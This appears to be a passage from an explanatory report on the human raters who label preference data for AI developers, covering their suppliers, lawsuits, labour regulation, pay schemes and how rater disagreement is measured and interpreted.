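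An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company had been winding down its use of Scale before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data, and that Scale had met only a small fraction of its needs. Forbes had already reported that the work was winding down. Google's plan is better evidence than OpenAI's departure that the investment put customers off.

Mercor gained from the change. Its revenue quadrupled between Meta's investment in Scale and October 2025, according to people familiar with the business quoted in Livemint's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT's expertise is now valued at $10 billion*. Scale reportedly cut 14% of its staff about a month after the deal.

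Scale is still in business in late 2026. In July it appointed Francis deSouza, a former senior executive at Google Cloud, as chief executive, and the announcement named Wang as chairman. Scale says many of the major AI developers still rely on its data to develop models, but it doesn't name them. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that the company has just cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves these developers. Scale says it is restructuring to suit customers' changing needs and is still investing in that business. It has turned more towards large companies and government agencies, and Forbes expects its revenue to pass $1 billion this year.

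OpenAI could replace Scale fairly easily. Scale had more to lose, since its business depended on competing developers all trusting it with their plans. The move also affected whose judgments OpenAI received. Metz reports that OpenAI came to rely more on newer providers such as Mercor, whose raters have professional backgrounds. When a developer changes supplier, its rater pool changes too, and outsiders usually can't tell.

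### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers breached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free tool that millions of developers use to connect their software to AI services. This was a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a component that many companies install and can then gain access to all of them. Livemint reports that the attack on LiteLLM was linked to a group called TeamPCP. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility for the breach at Mercor and posted samples of what it said was stolen data. The samples included Slack material and two videos that seemed to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

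Mercor said that it was one of thousands of companies affected, and that it had moved promptly to contain the problem and brought in outside investigators. It wouldn't comment then on whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other major AI developers reviewed theirs. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* argues that clients mainly feared competitors would learn their training methods.

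By 23 April, the contractors had filed at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of their job interviews, biometric data from their faces and screenshots of their computers. Some of the claims are about Mercor's ordinary business. Plaintiffs say Mercor monitored their computers and shared the data with clients, used their interviews to train AI, and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies.

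Mercor replied that it would "strongly dispute the speculative claims" and present the facts in court. It said it takes the privacy of customers, contractors and interviewees very seriously and complies with all relevant laws. By July it was describing the effect on customer and contractor data as "very limited", according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. That finding came from Mercor's own investigation, so the lawsuits may give a fuller picture if the company has to hand over records in any of them.

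Mercor kept growing after the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers in July, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also lists Google. On 10 November the company announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). This valuation was twice that of a year earlier, but below the estimate of about $24 billion for Surge AI in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

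Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the company has more than 100 customers and takes in $3 billion a year at its current rate. That figure counts everything customers pay. In July contractors were reportedly getting 60% to 70% of customers' payments. If that share still holds, Mercor keeps $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a year.

Competing developers had trusted the same supplier with confidential work, and the supplier relied on a free tool it didn't control. One breach could therefore expose all the developers. Dividing the work among five firms would limit what any one breach could reveal, but all five would then hold data worth stealing. It isn't clear why OpenAI and Anthropic stayed. They may have believed Mercor's account of the damage, or they may have been unable to find so many experts quickly elsewhere.

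Suppliers can also depend too heavily on a client. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Meta ended a major contract with Sama in April 2026, and that Sama then announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi. Meta and Sama had been in court since 2022 over conditions for content moderators. Sama has defended its record, saying it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was winding down and selling its assets.

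Hiring an outsourcing contractor doesn't necessarily protect the client from lawsuits. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that its foreign companies could not be sued in Kenya because they did not operate there, according to The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026).

### Contractors or employees?

Sama's workers were employees. Mercor, Scale and Surge have mostly treated raters as independent contractors, a legal category for people who run their own businesses and sell a service. In California, contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay, rest breaks or repayment of expenses.

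A company there can't make someone a contractor just by writing it into the agreement. Under the state's "ABC test", a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade of the same kind. The second condition looks hard to meet for a firm that sells labels, and any screenshots or time limits it uses to maintain quality could be evidence that it controls the worker.

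Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale and HireArt on these grounds in December 2024. He alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims. It later agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, and a judge has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, sees the payment as a sign that the test is hard for Scale to meet. That may be right, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and the settlement doesn't resolve the legal question.

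Several similar cases have followed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) covers one against Surge, whose annotators worked on projects for Meta and OpenAI. Mercor faced three class actions over its use of contractors before the breach. In July, Morse (2026) reported a suit on behalf of thousands of college students and others who had trained AI models. Federal regulators have been less active. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor had dropped an investigation of Scale.

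On 12 June 2026 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted an international standard on platform work, Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigned for strong protections during the negotiations, notes that it covers online work, including data labelling. Governments that ratify it must make sure that workers' legal status reflects how they actually work and are paid.

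Some protections in the ILO's platform work standard apply regardless of a worker's employment status, including the right to form a union and bargain collectively, safe working conditions, and bans on discrimination and forced labour. According to Human Rights Watch, the standard requires a minimum wage only for employees, and governments need only consider extending it to other workers. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) describes the wage rule as covering all workers, but its summary is less detailed.

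The convention also lets workers ask for a written explanation and a human review when an automated decision stops their pay or suspends their account. A rater locked out by Mercor's software could use that right. It doesn't seem to help a rater whose labels the firm pays for and then discards without telling them, so the firm would still influence which feedback reaches the developer.

The convention has no force in countries that haven't ratified it. The US, home to Scale, Surge and Mercor, voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it. The UK abstained.

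The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is further along. It covers companies that organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, as Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains. The work must take place in the EU, but the company can be anywhere. A rater in Lisbon working under Mercor's monitoring software would probably be covered, but one in Nairobi would not. An outsourcing contractor that relied entirely on human supervisors might not be covered either.

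When the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date, according to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

The directive uses "intermediary" more narrowly, to mean a firm between the platform and the worker, as HireArt was in California. It applies the presumption only to the platform and leaves each country to choose how to protect people hired through an intermediary, for example by making both companies liable. Poland's draft law would extend the presumption to intermediaries, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

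EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), though several others already have some of the rules in place. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

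At the ILO, employers' representatives argued for more flexible and less prescriptive rules. Platforms also use flexibility to recruit raters, and McKinney alleged in a complaint that Scale promised it, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). The employers' argument has some force for this work because developers order data in bursts. A project may need 300 chemists for two weeks and none the week after. A doctor with a full-time job might rate answers for three hours on a Sunday but would not accept a regular shift. If firms had to offer everyone fixed hours, they would probably hire fewer people and give each of them more work, which would narrow the rater pool.

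Contractor status doesn't guarantee that freedom, though. On paper, Katya could choose when to work, but she often left dinner half eaten because tasks announced on Slack would be gone within minutes. Employment doesn't have to mean fixed shifts either, since a firm could let employees choose their own hours and still owe them the minimum wage. But if the firm also had to pay them for time spent waiting, it would have a reason to employ fewer people, so better protection for raters could still leave a developer with a smaller pool.

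## How raters are paid and what pay does to their judgments

A firm can pay raters, whether employees or contractors, by the label, by the hour, or only for labels that pass a check. Some projects offer recognition instead of money, as the volunteer project OpenAssistant did with points.

| Scheme | What earns the reward | What it encourages | Easiest way to abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Each completed task | Speed and volume | Clicking without reading |
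| Hourly pay | Time spent working | Staying on the job, and sometimes care | Working slowly, or leaving the screen on |
| Quality bonus | Passing a check | Doing well on whatever the check measures | Spotting the check, or guessing what the checker wants |
| Points or credit | Contributions that others can see | Status and attachment to the project | Piling up easy contributions |

If each comparison takes five minutes, a developer that pays $18 an hour spends the same amount as one that pays $1.50 per comparison. But a rater paid per comparison who spends another five minutes checking whether a quoted statistic is real gives up the $1.50 they could have earned on the next comparison, while an hourly rater is paid for that time.

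Many projects mix the schemes. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, let people who supplied new exam questions choose between cash and co-authorship. Those who took cash got 50 cents a question for 300 to 500 questions, rising to 70 cents in the top tier. Past 2,000 questions, they got only $50 for each further thousand, or 5 cents a question. The rising rate rewards people for supplying many questions, but the drop after 2,000 gives them little financial reason to supply far more than the others.

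Researchers disagree about whether to pay by time or by the piece when tasks vary in difficulty. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) paid annotators by time to look for contradictions between peer reviews of scientific papers, because some reviews were much longer and more technical than others. Each pair of reviews took 30 to 40 minutes on average. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024) also had annotators read papers of varying difficulty, but paid per paper, arguing that paying by time could harm quality. Both projects limited annotators to six hours a day. With piece rates, annotators who get hard papers earn less for their time, while hourly pay shifts that cost to the employer, who also pays for any time wasted.

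*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, favors hourly pay. It recommends basing the rate on observed completion times and paying more for complex items, because a flat fee per task leaves slow and careful people with a very low wage. According to *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), flat fees are the usual choice in crowdsourcing because they are convenient and easy to budget for.

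### Anthropic's two groups of raters

In Bai and colleagues' 2022 project, about 30 regular raters got the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pays per task, and the rest from Upwork, where it was easy to pay by the hour. In a typical week, the MTurk raters supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons.

If each half had exactly 15 people, the average MTurk rater supplied between 5.3% and 5.7% of the week's comparisons and the average Upwork rater between 1.0% and 1.3%. The average MTurk rater therefore supplied as many comparisons as four to six Upwork raters.

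Bai and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. MTurk raters tended to take on more work, and their pay encouraged them to have quicker conversations with the model. The weekly totals can't separate these effects, since a fourfold gap could come from twice the hours at twice the speed or from four times the hours at the same speed. Anthropic had also picked its regular MTurk raters for being prolific, so they might well have produced more under any pay scheme. Late in the project, the Upwork raters got an option to edit the model's answers, which probably slowed them down a little. The comparison therefore shows who supplied the labels, but not how much would have changed if everyone had earned an hourly wage.

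Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms like Upwork, because raters there were paid by the hour. They also kept using MTurk, where raters produced data much faster. Every comparison counted equally when they fitted the model, so the hourly raters, whose pay seemed better suited to careful work, had a fifth of the influence or less.

Piece rates also need constant adjustment. Some of the project's answers came from a system that usually wrote 16 candidates and showed the one a reward model scored highest, so raters had to wait longer. With a fixed fee per conversation, a rater's hourly wage falls by a third if a conversation takes fifteen minutes instead of ten. The raters pointed out the delay, and Anthropic raised the fee. It also often paid bonuses to MTurk raters who ran into technical problems, and tried to keep everyone's pay well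 above California's minimum wage.

Quick raters supply more labels than slow raters who work the same hours, whether the developer pays by the hour or by the piece. Suppose ten quick raters make 30 comparisons an hour, ten slow ones make 10, and all of them work ten hours. The quick raters supply 3,000 of the 4,000 labels, or 75%. Under a piece rate, they also earn three times as much per hour, so the slow raters have more reason to leave. If the slow raters cut their hours by half, the quick raters' share rises to 86%. Hourly pay removes the gap in hourly earnings, but the developer would still have to cap or reweight the labels to equalise the shares.

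### Does more money buy better work?

In an early MTurk experiment, Mason and Watts (2009) paid people different fixed rates per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked. Mao, Kamar and colleagues recount in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that people did more tasks when the rate was higher but did them no better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, in which people who were paid more also came to think the work was worth more, and so felt no better rewarded than those paid less. People put in more effort when they were paid only after finishing a whole bundle of tasks than when they were paid for each one.

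If preference comparisons work the same way, a developer that doubles its piece rate will get more labels from the raters most willing to keep going, but the labels won't be better. The higher rate would mostly increase the share of labels that come from raters who already supply many.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested whether a bonus for good work does better than a higher rate of pay. They asked 1,000 MTurk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes, and offered everyone 50 cents. Some workers got nothing more, some got an extra dollar however well they did, and some got the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

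Workers offered a conditional bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered no bonus. So did workers who got the dollar automatically, which contradicts the earlier finding that higher pay doesn't improve quality. But the cost per worker was $1.50 with the automatic dollar and 97 cents with the conditional bonus, which fewer than half of the workers earned.

Ho and colleagues think they can explain the contradiction. They told some workers that they would receive their 50 cents as long as they found one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than those without it. Workers without the guarantee had apparently assumed that poor work might go unpaid. On MTurk, a customer can reject a task, and the worker then loses the fee and gets a lower approval rating, which affects which jobs they can get. An ordinary piece rate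 on MTurk is therefore already a kind of performance pay, with a standard the worker has to guess, and a higher rate gives workers more to lose. In many of the earlier experiments, the tasks were easy or the instructions made the standard clear, so extra money could do less to improve the work.

Ho and colleagues describe a worker as choosing a level of quality $q$ to maximise

$$p \Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b \Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q),$$

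where $p$ is the base payment, $b$ is the bonus, and $c(q)$ is what it costs the worker, in effort, to reach that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. If reading the article twice raises the perceived chance of a bonus from 40% to 60%, a bonus of one dollar makes the second reading worth 20 cents, while a five-cent bonus makes it worth only one cent. In the experiments, a five-cent bonus did no visible good. Across the sizes they tried, each extra dollar of bonus went with 1.4 more mistakes found.

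The exact standard mattered less, as long as it seemed reachable. Bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the mistakes others found both seemed to help, though the evidence for the 25% threshold was weaker. Requiring workers to find all of them had no clear effect. Workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes found 1.9 more than workers who had to find five, even though there were 20 mistakes, which made the two targets equal. The first group may have kept looking because they didn't know how many mistakes there were.

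The bonus helped people spot differences between pairs of images, but had no clear effect when they copied out handwriting or transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers copying handwriting had little room to improve, since they already got 95% of the words right without a bonus. Those transcribing recordings got only 75% right, but it seems they could not hear the words any better by trying harder.

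Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people do it better when they put in more effort. Proofreaders found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent, but transcribers who took longer were no more accurate. These are only correlations, and workers who are good at proofreading may also enjoy spending time on it. Still, before offering a bonus, developers can cheaply test a task by paying a few people a flat fee and checking whether the slower ones do better.

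Preference comparisons include some judgments that effort can improve and some that it can't. Bai and colleagues' raters rewarded dead web addresses, many of which they could have caught with a few seconds' effort, and a large bonus could improve that kind of judgment. But no amount of effort will reveal the correct choice between two sympathetic replies to a bereaved person, so a bonus there could only reward agreement with whoever wrote the test.

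More time can also change the kind of mistake people make. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that seemed to come from an AI system, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Those who spent the most time overall were more accurate and caught more of the errors, but they also changed more correct labels.

### What people do when the pay rule has a gap

Mao and colleagues compared pay schemes on a task with known answers. The task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front. The researchers had MTurk workers search 250 graphs with simulated dips and 750 without. Some workers earned money per graph, some per unit of time, and some for each dip they marked. Total pay was about the same under all three schemes.

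Before starting, the researchers closed an obvious loophole in each pay scheme. Workers paid per graph could click straight through, so each graph stayed up for at least five seconds. Workers paid per dip could mark the whole page, so the researchers allowed at most eight marks per graph. Workers paid by the hour could collect money for doing nothing, so the session ended after three minutes without activity.

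Even with those limits, the schemes led to significant differences in quality and time spent. With suitable pay, the workers matched the volunteers' accuracy and may have worked faster. When Mao and colleagues asked people why they had stopped, many said they were worried about the quality of their work. On a platform where rejected tasks damage a worker's record, a difficult job may drive away some of the most conscientious people first.

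Most people don't cheat even when they safely can. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2016) describes an experiment in which 175 MTurk workers rolled a die in private and earned 25 cents for each point they reported. The reports averaged 3.91, compared with an expected 3.5 if everyone had been honest and 6 if everyone had claimed the maximum. When 232 other workers each reported thirty rolls, which makes lying easier to detect, the average was 3.57, and only one person claimed a six every time. A single cheat can still do a lot of damage. In another study, one worker found a bug that allowed repeat submissions, and Vaughan's team paid that person more than 600 times.

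Besides pay, what workers know about a task's purpose affects their work. Vaughan also reports an experiment in which workers labelled medical images. Those told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers did more work than those told nothing about the purpose, but were no more accurate. Those told that their labels would be thrown away did about as much work as the group told nothing, but did it worse. Raters on code-named projects resemble the group told nothing, so secrecy may reduce the number of labels developers get.

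### Paying for right answers

To pay a quality bonus, a developer needs a way to measure quality. The traditional method is to use gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, and mix them in with the other tasks so that raters can't tell them apart. The developer counts how many each rater gets right and uses the result to decide who gets a bonus or who stays on the project.

Bai and colleagues found this hard to apply. Their raters wrote their own messages to the model, so they didn't all rate the same items, and the models changed frequently. The team tried having raters review one another's conversations instead. But choosing between two answers got harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so raters who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A bonus based on that score would have paid raters to stick to easy subjects.

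In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) consider projects where all raters see ready-made pairs of answers. They argue that a good gold question must have a clear answer and look like an ordinary item. If people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer can't show whether the rater was careless. If a gold question looks different from the other items, raters may answer it carefully and rush the rest.

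To find such questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues run an existing reward model over the items and keep those where it predicts people's preferred answer with the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's predictions matched the human label for more than 90% of the items in the most confident tenth. They suggest having experts review the selection. They also recommend using a few dozen questions, perhaps up to a hundred, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

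They tested the idea with 90 raters on Prolific. Some saw gold questions chosen this way, and others saw a standard survey check, an item that tells the reader which option to select. Within each group, the researchers compared the accuracy of raters who got every check right with that of raters who missed at least one, using the remaining items. The gap was larger with the realistic gold questions, so these were better at identifying the more accurate raters. The test didn't compare ways of paying, so it doesn't show that a bonus tied to gold questions makes raters more careful.

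Requiring a perfect score for a bonus would be harsh, because a careful rater who agrees with the answer key 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 20 questions in a row right. The answer key can also be biased. If a reward model picks the questions, and its training data came mostly from a few people who prefer long answers, it may be very confident that the long answer is right. Raters who sincerely prefer short answers would then lose money because of earlier raters' preferences.

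### Paying raters to agree with themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check raters without an answer key. The firm shows a rater some items twice, well apart, and counts how often the two labels match. Because the check compares a rater's labels only with each other, someone with unusual tastes can pass as easily as anyone else.

They assume that a rater reads a fraction $\eta$ of the items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Even a careful rater may waver, so they add a number $\delta$, the chance that a carefully made second choice is no better than a coin toss. Then

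$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + (1 - \delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

The chance of matching an expert's label has a similar form, but in place of $1 - \delta$ it has a number that depends on how clear the choices are and whether the expert's taste is the same as the rater's. If careful raters and the expert would each pick the same answer 70% of the time, that number is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. With $\delta = 0.1$, the two checks give these results:

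| Share of items read carefully | Matches own earlier label | Matches the expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 56.4% |
| All | 95% | 58% |

Over 100 checked items, a fully careful rater matches their own earlier labels on about nine more items than a rater who is careful 80% of the time. If the labels are compared with an expert's instead, the difference is less than two matches, while chance alone typically moves the count by about five. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four real preference datasets they studied, an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a reasonably reliable verdict, even under very favourable assumptions. They point out that a firm that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling.

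The firm can then tie a rater's pay to the results of this check. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for effort the principal can't see. The firm first announces a payment rule. The rater then decides whether to take the job and how careful to be, weighing the money against the effort. The firm sees only how many of the $n$ repeated items match, so the rule must base payment on that number.

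In the ideal case, the firm could see how careful raters were and pay a fixed sum for exactly the amount of care it wanted. With a real check, even a careful rater can do badly by chance. The model assumes that raters dislike this risk, so the firm has to pay them extra to accept it, which is part of why it does worse than in the ideal case. If raters cared only about their average earnings, a suitable pay rule could close the gap completely.

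Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two pay rules. Under a pass/fail bonus, the rater gets an extra sum for reaching a set number of matches. Under proportional pay, earnings rise steadily with the share of matches. Both come close to the ideal if the firm checks enough items, since luck matters less in a large sample, but proportional pay approaches it faster. With $n$ repeated items, the gap from the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the bonus and $1/n$ for proportional pay. Going from 100 repeated items to 400 therefore cuts the gap to about 44% of its size under the bonus and 25% under proportional pay.

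The bonus does worse because once a rater is almost certain to pass, more care earns no more money, so the rater eases off until failure becomes a real possibility again. Under proportional pay, extra care always earns a little more. No other rule can shrink the gap at a faster rate than proportional pay, although another rule might come closer to the ideal for a given number of checks.

Firms and researchers use both rules, or something like them. *CRACKS* (2024) had MTurk workers mark geological faults in 400 images and paid them a dollar for each batch in which their consistency score passed a threshold, up to $20. *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems find relevant material, paid annotators $7 an hour, with an adjustment for quality of about 10%, or around 70 cents an hour. If Ho and colleagues' results carry over, an adjustment that small may not change much.

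In the self-consistency model, inattentive raters answer at random, but a bored rater can also follow a rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier labels every time without reading a word. Paying for consistency could make this habit more common, and it is worse than random clicking because it biases the labels in one direction, whereas random clicking mostly weakens the signal. A firm could look for such patterns or add a few gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

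The number of labels each rater supplies is also fixed in the model. The model can help a firm get more careful labels from each person, but it leaves out the choice of how many labels to produce, which mattered so much in Anthropic's project.

### What raters earn for the hours they spend

Academic projects often publish what they pay. The rates below cover several kinds of annotation work. Researchers set all of them, so they show what each project intended to pay rather than what raters generally earn.

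| Project | Who did the work | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *MRMR* | People labelling questions in their own academic field | $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality |
| PRISM | Online panel members in many countries | £9 an hour |
| *CRACKS* | MTurk workers | 12 cents an image plus bonuses, with a target of $15 an hour |
| *Annotator in the Loop* | Eight part-time annotators from a staffing agency | $15 an hour, later $18 for half of them |
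| *When Reviews Disagree* | Annotators reading scientific peer reviews | The standard wage of a doctoral research assistant |

What counts as good pay depends on where raters live. *MRMR* describes its $7 as competitive with what teaching assistants earned at the annotators' universities, though it is less than half the *CRACKS* team's target. A developer who compares only the dollar figures can't tell whether a rate is good pay or which countries it will attract raters from.

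In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), one of two four-person groups got a raise for working faster than the minimum speed with good agreement. Careful reading can produce good agreement, but once raters know that agreement pays, they also have a reason to choose the answer their colleagues are likely to choose. This is a problem if the developer wants to learn how much people differ.

The stated rate also may not apply to someone who leaves early. The *CRACKS* team expected the 400 images to take four to five hours, and someone who completed them all earned between $71.20 and $91.20. The fee per image began to rise only after the first 240. A person who stopped there would have earned $28.80 before any consistency bonus, or roughly $10 to $12 an hour. This schedule gives people a good reason to finish, but it pays less per image to anyone who can't.

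Piece rates depend on a guess about how long a task takes, which can be wrong. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* cites a case in which researchers ended up paying 16% less than the minimum hourly wage they had intended. It proposes controlling the time instead, by showing each picture for between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds. That might be fair for sorting photographs, but if raters were comparing two long answers about a tenancy dispute, a tight limit would favour whichever looked better at a glance.

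An advertised rate also leaves out unpaid hours, such as the time Katya, the Mercor writer, spent waiting for tasks to appear on Slack. Suppose a firm offers $2 per comparison and estimates six minutes for each, so it advertises the job at $20 an hour. In one week, a careful rater completes 40 comparisons at eight minutes each, which takes 5 hours and 20 minutes. The rater also spends an hour on an unpaid test and an hour and 40 minutes waiting for tasks. The firm rejects four of the comparisons and pays $72 for the rest, so the rater earns $9 an hour for eight hours.

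A hasty rater facing the same test and wait takes four minutes per comparison, has eight labels rejected instead of four, and earns $64 in 5 hours and 20 minutes, or $12 an hour. Rejecting twice as many of the hasty rater's labels was not enough to make careful work pay better. The firm could change that by paying for the time careful work takes or by rejecting more labels, though stricter rejection would also take money from careful raters who simply disagreed.

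Unpaid time at the start of a job also affects who joins the pool. Suppose qualifying for a project takes two unpaid hours and the work then pays $20 an hour. Counting the unpaid time, someone who then works 100 hours averages $19.61 an hour, while someone who works only four averages $13.33. A doctor with a few free hours on a Sunday therefore has much less reason to apply than someone who plans to work full time.

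## Telling a careless label from a real disagreement

Before a firm rejects a label or withholds a bonus, it has to decide that the rater did something wrong. Often it can see only that the label differs from someone else's. Labels can differ for at least four reasons, and carelessness is only part of one.

| Why labels differ | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater doesn't notice that an answer gives the wrong dose of a drug | The rater changes the label once someone points out the mistake |
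| Ambiguity in the task | A prompt tells a model to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes the server, and the other shows a command prompt | The disagreement shrinks once the prompt or the instructions are clearer |
| Stable difference of value | One rater wants a model to refuse to say how to hit a disobedient dog, and another wants it to answer | Each makes the same choice weeks later, under other wordings and on related questions |
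| Change within one rater | Someone scores a reply 10 on one day and 100 on another | The person's own labels differ when they see the same item again |

Raters who interpret an ambiguous instruction differently can easily seem to disagree about values. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass any test of consistency, but a clearer instruction might end their disagreement.

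Statistical analysis of the labels can't always reveal why raters disagreed. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) divide the Bradley–Terry score gap between two answers by a noise scale that can vary between prompts. A 73% preference for one answer then fits a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 and a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2 equally well. Their method also uses how strongly raters preferred an answer, but they concede that the noise it finds may come from unsure raters or from a hard or unclear task.

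### What an agreement rate measures

The agreement rate is how often two judges of the same item give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck, and the amount of luck depends on the task. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate to expect if each judge kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

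Suppose two raters check 100 replies for harmful content. Each flags 10, but only 4 of those are the same replies. They agree on these 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, so their agreement rate is 88%. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so their kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Two other raters compare pairs of answers, each choosing the left answer half the time, and agree on 75%. Chance agreement is 50% here, so their kappa is 0.5, higher than the first pair's even though their agreement rate is lower.

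In Anthropic's 2022 project, researchers agreed with their raters on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which they called poor compared with similar projects. If both groups chose each side half the time, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.26. Either careless labels or real disagreement could have produced this figure.

| What might have happened | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
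| The better answer was obvious to everyone in 26% of comparisons, and both groups guessed on the rest | 26% + half of 74% = 63% |
| Every comparison had a right answer, which the researchers always found and the raters found 63% of the time | 63% |
| Nobody made a mistake, but the groups wanted different things in 37% of comparisons | 63% |

The 63% agreement rate shows that the raters' labels were a poor substitute for the researchers' own, but not who was right, or whether anyone was. Ambiguity probably contributed to the disagreement, since Anthropic mostly let raters use their own idea of what was helpful or harmful.

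The largest reward model, trained on the raters' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This could be because a model fitted to many people's labels averages out their individual slips, which would mean that some of the gap was noise. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers suspected that the 320 comparisons were an unrepresentative sample.

### Why raters choose different answers

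Developers have often taken the majority label for each item and treated the rest as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the dissenting labels were mistakes. They used two datasets, MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did.

Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa, which penalises a complete reversal more than a small difference, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

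The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. The length of the answers was the most common cause, cited in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, the two answers to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

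This is good evidence that most dissent in these datasets wasn't just carelessness, but the exact percentages are less reliable than they look. When three of the researchers independently sorted the same 50 cases from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. They also had only one judgment of each pair from each rater, so a vote for the short answer could reflect a lasting preference or momentary impatience.

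Zhang and colleagues also found that the reward models they trained favoured one answer about as firmly when raters had split as when they had agreed. Training on every label instead of just the majority label didn't fix this. Earlier users of HelpSteer2 would have had trouble noticing the problem because its original release left out the items with high disagreement.

### When raters disagree with themselves

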